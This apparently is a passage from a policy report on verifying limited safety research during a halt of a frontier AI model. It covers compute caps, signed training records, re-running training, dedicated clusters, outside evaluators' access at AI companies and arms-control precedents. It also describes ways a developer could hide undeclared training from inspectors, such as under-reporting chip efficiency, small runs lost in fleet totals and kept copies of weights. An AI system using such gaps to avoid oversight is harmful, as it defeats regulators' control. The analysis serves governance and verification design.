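The last column helps explain the failure. With longer thinking, the reference copy solves 53% of the tasks without any training, so most of the gain was already available to anyone who could run the model. The remaining percentage point is too small to distinguish from chance. A regulator could reasonably let the honesty research continue, with 53% as the new baseline. If the reference copy had stayed at 50%, the training would probably have taught the branch something new, and the run should have stopped.

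The developer could publish the grader and report how much false claims fell and reasoning length increased. Competitors would then learn about a method that improves honesty and may also improve problem-solving, so the method would give the developer no secret advantage, though the developer would still have the improved branch. The transcripts of successful attacks should go only to the auditors.

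The destination test would keep the branch's weights and transcripts out of the next model, but the developer will want to use the honesty grader, which is the most valuable result of the research. The researchers could first try the grader on an older model, with and without a penalty for longer reasoning. If honesty improves even when the reasoning stays the same length, the developer can use the version with the penalty in its next model. If the researchers can't separate the gain in honesty from the gain in capability, the regulator has to decide whether the honesty is worth the extra capability.

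## How could the limits be checked?

Inspectors could check a declared training run fairly well with existing tools. An undeclared run is much harder to find, because a large AI company's chips could complete a typical safety fine-tuning run in a few seconds. The most practical arrangement is probably to keep every copy of the halted model on a small, separate cluster of metered chips, and to have auditors inside the company look for copies and runs elsewhere.

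The developer would have to show that:

- each declared run used the declared amount of compute
- each branch descends from the reference copy by the declared steps
- no undeclared runs took place

### The compute in a declared run

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways to measure training compute. One is the usual formula of 6 FLOP per active parameter for each training token. The other starts from the hardware:

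hardware estimate = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

One suggested check is to compare the compute estimated from the number of training tokens with the compute estimated from hardware use. Suppose a developer declares that it fine-tuned the illustrative halted model on 10^8 tokens, which takes 3×10^20 FLOP, and the job records show 100 H100 chips running for 2.1 hours. If each chip did about 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, 40% of its peak, the hardware estimate is also 3×10^20 FLOP. If the records showed ten hours, the developer would have to explain whether the chips had sat idle or had trained on more text.

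An honest developer might struggle to explain a gap between the compute it declared and what its chips could have done, because chips wait for data, crash and restart. But if inspectors accept any efficiency between 20% and 50% of peak, a developer could run its chips at 50%, report 20%, and use 2.5 times the compute it declared. Inspectors could avoid this by counting every chip-hour at peak speed. The 210 chip-hours in the example would then count as 7.4×10^20 FLOP, and the regulator would have to raise the cap in proportion to allow the same research.

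Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. Erben and colleagues note that they might be able to verify a customer's usage without seeing its proprietary information. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to do this. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes requiring whoever holds the chips to report their total computation to a government agency, and later having the hardware report directly to an international one.

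### Tracing a branch to the reference copy

A register of branches is only useful if the developer can't quietly rewrite it. The hashes that show whether a file of weights has changed can also protect the records of training:

record's fingerprint = hash(previous record's fingerprint, starting weights, data, code and settings, final weights)

The developer signs each record with a cryptographic key and immediately gives its fingerprint to inspectors. If someone later changes the training data listed in an old record, that record's fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. The first record of each branch must start from the reference copy's hash.

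Hashes and digital signatures are ordinary technology. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, independent scientists list hard-to-falsify audit trails among the main methods of verification. They expect any system for verifying compute to start with such trails or self-reporting, because sophisticated checks built into chips would take a few years to develop and install.

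An unbroken chain proves only that the developer hasn't changed its account, which may have been false from the start. For example, the developer may have declared 2,000 examples of honest answers but also trained on successful network attacks. Inspectors can test the account by repeating the training with the declared starting weights and data, then comparing the result with the declared branch.

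Inspectors might repeat only a sample of a long training run. Suppose the developer saved the weights after every hundredth of the run, and inspectors repeat five of the 100 stretches, chosen at random after they receive the records. If 20 stretches used undeclared data, the inspectors have a 68% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one stretch did, the chance is 5%.

Small research runs are easier to check this way, because inspectors can repeat the whole run. Repeating the fine-tuning run in the example would take 210 chip-hours. Repeating a branch at the suggested cap of 10^22 FLOP would take about 7,000, or three days on 100 chips. Repeating just 1% of the original pre-training would take 2 million chip-hours.

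The repeated run usually won't match the original exactly. Chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. Inspectors therefore can't just compare hashes of the final weights. They have to decide how large a difference to accept, and if they accept too large a difference, a little undeclared training could go undetected.

RL runs vary more because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. The developer would have to keep every attempt and its score. Inspectors could then use those records to repeat the weight updates and calculate how likely the saved model was to write the recorded attempts. They could also regrade a sample with the declared grader to see whether the scores match.

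A developer may not want inspectors to see its weights or training data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, can already support some forms of verification. The two sides agree on a program that both can review, each supplies private inputs, and they learn only the program's result. The Board describes using this to evaluate a model, but it might also work for repeating a short training run. The Board warns that some governments could probably break the protection. Re-running training still seems to be a proposal for frontier models, and no regulator appears to require it.

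### Why small runs are hard to find

The next table uses the same 4×10^14 FLOP per second for each chip.

| Training on the illustrative model | FLOP | Chip-hours | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10^8 tokens | 3×10^20 | 210 | 7.5 seconds | 2.1 hours |
| Suggested branch cap | 10^22 | 7,000 | 4 minutes | 3 days |
| Suggested cap on all branches | 3×10^23 | 210,000 | 2 hours | 87 days |
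| Original pre-training | 3×10^26 | 2×10^8 | 87 days | 238 years |

A fleet of 100,000 chips supplies 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 99% of them, the other 1% would cover about 3,400 of the small fine-tuning runs, or three times the suggested cap on all branches. To detect one such run from the total, inspectors would have to account for the fleet's time to within three parts in a million. A second pre-training run as large as the first would occupy the entire fleet for almost three months.

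The UN advisers favour basing verification on compute, partly because frontier training needs large, conspicuous data centres. That argument doesn't apply to a two-hour fine-tuning run on 100 chips. They describe one reporting scheme in which developers would notify a government before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would confirm the notification before granting access. The scheme would initially cover only large training runs. Aguirre's proposed register starts at 10^25 FLOP, more than 30,000 times the size of the fine-tuning run.

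The UN advisers and Erben and colleagues both include whistleblower protection among their methods. This can work for small runs as well as large ones, since an employee can notice a colleague breaking the rules without measuring compute use. But small runs may have fewer potential whistleblowers, because one or two people could carry one out, while many people would know about a frontier pre-training run.

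### Telling training from inference

If inspectors can't find a small run by counting chip-hours, they might try to recognise it by how the chips behave. In large-scale training, thousands of chips usually work in step and exchange updates after each batch of examples, so their power use and network traffic follow a regular pattern. The pattern tends to be less regular when chips serve many separate users.

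The UN advisers think inspectors can verify, now or in the near future, how much compute goes to training and how much to inference. For settings with less trust, they describe tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors that companies could add to existing data centres. These would record each chip's energy use and its communication with other chips, but could not show what the chips were calculating, so inspectors would have to infer the type of work from patterns in those records.

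Classifying workloads by the traffic between chips is least reliable for the small fine-tuning runs that matter here. Chips training a small adapter exchange far fewer updates than chips training every weight, so their traffic may look more like inference. Classification is probably more useful for finding a large training run that a company has described as customer service than for finding a small change to a halted model.

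RL makes the distinction between training and inference less clear because it combines the two. Writing the attempts, which is inference, takes only about a quarter of the FLOP, but if chips were a quarter as efficient at writing as at training, they would spend 57% of their time on it. A company may also use separate groups of chips for the two steps, in which case inspectors watching the chips that write the attempts would see only inference.

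A safety evaluation can look identical to the first half of RL because in both, the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. They differ in whether anyone later uses those results to update the weights, which could happen weeks afterwards on other chips. Erben and colleagues point out that synthetic data and self-play, in which a model learns by competing against itself, also blur the boundary. They recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to weight updates in deployed models, apart from specific exclusions. Nobody deploys research branches, so inspectors would need to apply the same principle to every update to those branches and use the signed records to trace the model's attempts to any later training.

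### Limits on the links between chips

Limiting the network between chips would make some training impractical, rather than just detecting it. Pre-training spreads a model and its data over thousands of chips that constantly exchange numbers. If only small groups of chips had fast links to one another, a company could still run many copies of a model, one in each group, but large-scale training would be much slower.

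Aguirre proposes a rule based on this. A cluster with fast links and a speed above 10^18 FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working. A 100-chip research cluster would be far below that threshold, so the rule would not affect the small runs.

A much lower threshold would interfere with permitted research. The illustrative model's weights take up about a terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least 13 linked chips. Training an adapter takes somewhat more memory than running the model, but the difference is too small for a network limit to reliably prevent adapter training while still allowing the model to run.

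The hardware for enforcing such limits between rival countries does not exist yet. According to the UN advisers, the most optimistic experts think useful verification built into chips could reach large-scale production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

### A dedicated research cluster

These problems become much smaller if the developer may use the halted model only on a dedicated cluster. A cluster of 100 H100s supplies 72,000 chip-hours a month, few enough for inspectors to match every job to a signed record. They could also require software that blocks any job that lacks one. The meters alone would not be enough, because a 1% error could hide three of the small fine-tuning runs each month.

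The number of chips also sets a limit that doesn't depend on honest records. Even running at their theoretical peak for a whole year, 100 H100s could do only about 3×10^24 FLOP of standard 16-bit calculations, or 1% of the compute used in the original training. At a more realistic speed, they could use up the suggested training and inference caps in about 116 days, since the two caps total 4×10^23 FLOP. The cluster would therefore be large enough for the research but much too small to repeat pre-training.

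An undeclared run elsewhere would require a copy of the weights outside the cluster. A slow outgoing connection makes it harder to take a new copy. At one megabyte per second, sending out the text from a 10^9-token test campaign would take just over an hour, while sending the terabyte of weights would take almost 12 days. An adapter could be sent out in minutes, so a person would still have to check outgoing files.

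Copies that already existed when the halt began are the harder problem. A developer may have stored the model in several data centres for testing, backup or internal use. It can show inspectors that it deleted the known copies, but it can't prove that nobody kept another one. Inspectors would have to compare storage records, search the company's systems and interview the people who had access.

If the parties don't trust whoever operates the cluster, they could adapt a proposal from the UN advisers' brief for neutral data centres that several parties would build and physically secure together. The proposal is meant for sensitive work between states, but a regulator and a company could use a simpler version, such as a locked room that neither can enter alone.

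### What the first embedded evaluators could see

In autumn 2026, AI companies began giving outside evaluators access to their internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because compute and training information is commercially sensitive. It therefore gave a team from METR "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings.

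The table combines terms from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's statements quoted by thezvi.

| Evaluator | What it can use | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company computers and offices for six people, with access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
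| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and saved copies, training data, and records of training interventions, for six people over four months | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved copies, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest RL run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected evaluations and safety case documents, for six weeks from early December | Can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI decides whether to grant more access |
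| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR is in a clearly better position at Anthropic than it was before. In 2025, it reviewed the company's report on sabotage risks using internal documents that Anthropic shared, written answers and interviews with key employees. Its staff can now look through internal systems themselves. CNA reports that Anthropic can't veto the findings, although it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly.

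The remaining restrictions would matter under a halt. The usual formula for training compute uses the number of active parameters, and an auditor who can't see the architecture may have to accept the company's figure. Redactions also limit what the public can check. In its assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, METR could state which conclusions depended on redacted information but couldn't show readers that evidence. A regulator would need to see the unredacted version.

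Of the OpenAI assignments, METR's is the most similar to an inspection of research on a halted model. METR can examine copies of the model saved during one RL run, along with the model's attempts and the monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within that run. A halt would worsen a problem with Transluce's terms, which don't let it publish anything about an internal-only model, because a halted model might well be internal-only. Transluce's full report would go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

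Critics consider the access OpenAI gives evaluators too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, reposting an NPR report). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's September promise of employee-level access.

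These evaluators mainly study how models behave and whether safeguards work. None of their assignments, as the companies describe them, involves counting compute or searching for undeclared training. An auditor doing that would need job, storage and network records from the whole company, including the parts that supposedly have no copy of the halted model. The auditor would also need to be able to choose which runs to examine without the company's approval and interview any employee privately. METR proposed private staff interviews as a general condition for such work in October, the day before Anthropic announced its access.

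## Have numerical limits on permitted research worked in arms control?

A numerical limit works best when research needs far less of something than a weapons programme does. It is much less effective at containing knowledge. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal both allowed limited research on things they restricted. Negotiators of the nuclear test ban considered allowing very small explosions but decided against it.

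### Chemical weapons: from 100 grams to a tonne

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries make small amounts of the chemicals on its most restricted list, Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents such as sarin. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows their use only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A country may hold at most 1 tonne of these chemicals in total at any time and acquire at most 1 tonne in a year. Even below these limits, it must be able to justify the amounts for those purposes.

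| Place of production | Yearly limit | Purposes | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | The national total of 1 tonne | All four | Yes |
| One other facility for protective work | 10 kg | Protective | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | 10 kg each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Yes |
| Laboratories | Under 100 g each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No |

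The convention also limits the equipment at the small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. Like the 100-chip cluster suggested for a halted model, these limits restrict what the facility could produce even if its records were false.

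A country must send a detailed description of a new facility to the convention's inspectorate at least 180 days before work begins there. Every year it declares what each facility made, used and stored, and what it plans to make next. Inspectors visit the facilities and can monitor them with their own instruments. At the small-scale facility they check that the declared quantities are correct and that the total does not exceed 1 tonne. At the other declared facilities they also check that nobody is making undeclared chemicals or diverting declared ones, and that the amounts fit the stated need.

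Research needs far less material than an arsenal does. Armies stockpiled thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons during the Cold War, and a country can't build anything similar from a 1-tonne allowance. But the allowance is enough for a terrorist attack, since a few kilograms of nerve agent could kill many people. The annex describes how the limits are meant to work, but it doesn't record how often anyone has broken them.

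A university that makes 50 g of a Schedule 1 chemical for medical research doesn't have to declare it, but a defence laboratory that makes the same amount for protective work does. The work closest to weapons must therefore be declared however small the amount. A research exemption for AI could usefully make a similar distinction, letting researchers do very small training runs without approval unless a run trains the skill that triggered the halt. The MIRI draft makes no such distinction below 10^22 FLOP.

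A limit tied to a list also has to keep up with new discoveries. In 2019, countries added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. These were the first additions since the convention took effect, according to the *Declarations Handbook* (2022) from the OPCW, which carries out the inspections. A list of restricted training methods would probably need changes much more often.

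### Iran's centrifuges

Centrifuges spin uranium gas to produce a stream richer in uranium-235, which can fuel a reactor or, at high enough concentrations, a bomb. Engineers connect them in groups called cascades. A better centrifuge enriches uranium faster, so a country that develops one needs fewer machines to make material for a bomb.

In the 2015 deal, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Iran accepted specific limits on centrifuge research for eight years, followed by "gradual evolution". The details are in the EEAS's copy of *Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service. For ten years, Iran could test only four advanced types with uranium:

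- IR-4: a single machine and a cascade of up to 10
- IR-5: a single machine
- IR-6 and IR-8: single machines and small cascades, growing to as many as 30 machines of each type after eight and a half years

The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, for enrichment at its main plant, Natanz. A test cascade of 30 machines is about 0.6% of that number. Before the deal, Iran had been testing cascades of 164 advanced machines.

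The research also must not accumulate enriched uranium. For the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades, Iran agreed to mix the enriched and depleted streams back together through welded pipes, so nobody could draw off either one. Engineers could then test a cascade for years without adding to Iran's stockpile.

Inspectors can count machines and material. About 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m went into storage at Natanz under monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. The Iran nuclear deal gave the IAEA daily access to the site on request and let it keep an inventory of rotor tubes, a critical centrifuge part, for 20 years.

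Knowledge was much harder to limit. Running a test cascade teaches engineers how centrifuges behave together and why they fail, whatever happens to the uranium afterwards. The deal also let Iran design new centrifuges on computers, including at universities, and required approval only before it built a prototype for mechanical testing. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2016), Iran said it intended to expand its centrifuge programme rapidly as the limits ended, which would shorten the time it needed to make enough material for a bomb. The permitted research was partly preparation for that expansion. The deal put centrifuges into storage, but it could not remove whatever Iran's engineers had learned by the time it collapsed.

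The negotiators banned some research outright because it was more directly useful for building a bomb. The EEAS text permanently forbids Iran to use computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices. The text also bans research on plutonium or uranium metallurgy for 15 years, although Iran could ask after ten years to study a uranium-metal reactor fuel. A limit on quantity would make little sense for simulations, which use no uranium and can be copied.

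The deal also contains a precedent for releasing a budget in instalments. If Iran couldn't buy fuel for its Tehran research reactor, the other parties would supply uranium enriched to 19.75% in batches of about 5 kg, sending each new batch only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had made the last one into fuel or targets for the reactor. Releasing a branch's compute in stages, as suggested earlier, would be less secure because someone could copy the branch before its re-test, and uranium can't be copied.

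### Why the test ban chose zero

Negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty began in Geneva in 1994. The five recognised nuclear powers wanted to keep the right to some very small explosions, but the largest limit they sought was more than 200,000 times the smallest. Their positions in the table come from *Unfinished Business*, a history published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). The last column draws on two 1995 reports, *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions* by Cochran and Paine, and *Nuclear Testing* by Drell, Cornwall and colleagues. A boosted weapon uses a little fusion fuel to increase the energy from fission.

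| Yield, in TNT equivalent | Who favoured it | What tests at about this yield could teach |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 kg (4 lb) | United States | Whether a weapon stays safe if its explosive goes off by accident, and how plutonium behaves under pressure |
| 45 kg | United Kingdom | Much the same, with clearer measurements and fewer tests |
| 10 tonnes | Russia | How to make a more advanced fission weapon light enough for a missile |
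| 100 to 300 tonnes | France | Whether a new boosted design begins to work |
| About 500 tonnes | China, if there had to be a limit, and the Pentagon in 1995 | Whether boosting still works in a rebuilt weapon |

The American figure came from a safety standard. The United States considered a warhead safe if an accidental detonation at one point had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above 4 lb.

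Drell and colleagues belonged to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. They found that the smallest tests would add little to confidence in existing American weapons, because researchers would have to alter a weapon drastically to keep its yield so low. Tests of up to 100 tonnes could be misleading. Tests of 500 tonnes could add some confidence in a rebuilt weapon, but only if they continued indefinitely, which would turn the ban into a treaty that merely limited the size of tests.

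Cochran and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned for a complete ban. They thought that a country developing its first weapons could learn a lot from tests of between a few tonnes and a few tens of tonnes. If both reports were right, a limit high enough to help the United States maintain its arsenal would also have helped other countries develop new weapons.

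Small tests were also hard to keep within their stated purpose. Cochran and Paine report that the United States appears to have used at least one very small test to develop a tactical warhead during the testing moratorium that began in 1958. Some American safety tests also exceeded the 4 lb standard by tens or hundreds of tons. Cochran and Paine also warn that a country could use permitted tests to prepare several new designs and then test them at full scale if the treaty ended. A developer could likewise use short RL runs during a halt to prepare larger runs for when the halt ends.

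France and Britain at first wanted the treaty to allow occasional safety tests in "exceptional circumstances". According to UNIDIR, the other nuclear powers shared non-nuclear countries' concern that nobody could verify whether such a test was being used to improve a weapon. France and Britain dropped the proposal in April 1995. Exempting AI research by purpose raises the same verification problem.

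Policing a small allowance would have been difficult, though perhaps not impossible. Preparations for a permitted test could look like preparations for a larger, forbidden one at the same site. Drell and colleagues thought on-site inspectors could measure a test's neutrons without learning secrets about the bomb's design. But the nuclear powers would have had to admit inspectors, and Cochran and Paine expected the detailed rules to take a long time to negotiate.

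Politics also pushed the negotiators towards zero. Non-nuclear countries objected to special rights for nuclear powers. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, China rejected the American idea that 4 lb counted as zero and feared that it lacked the technology to benefit from such small tests. In June 1995, France announced that it would resume full-scale testing, which set off protests and boycotts worldwide. JASON's summary became public on 4 August. France accepted zero on 10 August, and President Clinton followed the next day. Technical advice helped, but the nuclear powers' failure to agree on a number probably mattered as much.

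The zero-yield limit on nuclear tests left some disputes unresolved. The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* says that the ban does not allow even a milligram of explosive yield, but that the treaty never defines a "nuclear explosion". The National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings* (2025) still finds confusion over what "zero yield" means. Countries may also carry out subcritical experiments, which compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. When the United States announced a series of these experiments in 1995, other negotiators became less confident that the treaty would restrain new weapons.

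A zero limit is also hard to verify. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) concluded that nobody could rule out very small tests in Russia or China without access to their test sites. It also mentioned a dispute over whether Russia considered tests of up to 100 kg allowed. The advantage of a zero limit is that inspectors who confirm any explosive yield don't have to work out whether it was 1 kg or 10.

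Much weapons work continued without test explosions. The National Research Council found that the nuclear powers had maintained their arsenals and could probably modify weapons within the range of designs they had already tested. A new nuclear state could also make some progress without testing. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) notes that the Hiroshima bomb was used without a prior nuclear test. A test ban makes advanced new designs much harder to trust, but it can't prevent all development.

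### Is there a similar gap for a halted model?

Large-scale RL training at DeepSeek's 2025 share would take about ten thousand times as much compute as most individual safety runs. A compute cap can therefore prevent such training while allowing most safety runs, much as the chemical limits prevent the production of an arsenal while allowing research. A cap can't do the same for small capability runs such as s1, which use about as much compute as safety runs.

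Materials also differ from weights and methods in ways that make a numerical limit weaker for AI:

- A laboratory that uses up 50 g of a nerve agent must make more, and the new batch counts towards its limit. Researchers can run a branch as often as they like and copy it without further training, so a training cap counts only the compute that made it.
- An engineer who perfects a centrifuge still needs a factory and thousands of machines before the country can enrich uranium on a large scale, and inspectors can look for them. A developer that discovers a better training method may be able to use it immediately on chips it already owns.

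The test ban only partly supports a read-only exemption. Forbidding every weight update would avoid a dispute over where to set the limit, but developers could still argue about whether steering vectors count as weight updates, as governments argue about what counts as a nuclear explosion. The case for a limit of zero was strong in 1995 partly because the smallest tests were of so little use in maintaining existing weapons, whereas small weight updates are much more useful for safety research.

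The Iran deal is a better precedent because it combined limits on quantity with bans. Its annex forbids certain explosive detonation systems unless a joint commission of the parties approves them for a non-nuclear purpose and their use is monitored. A research exemption could put ordinary safety fine-tuning under a compute cap but forbid training in the skill that triggered the halt unless the regulator approved the particular experiment. Relearning trials would need that approval even if they used very little compute.
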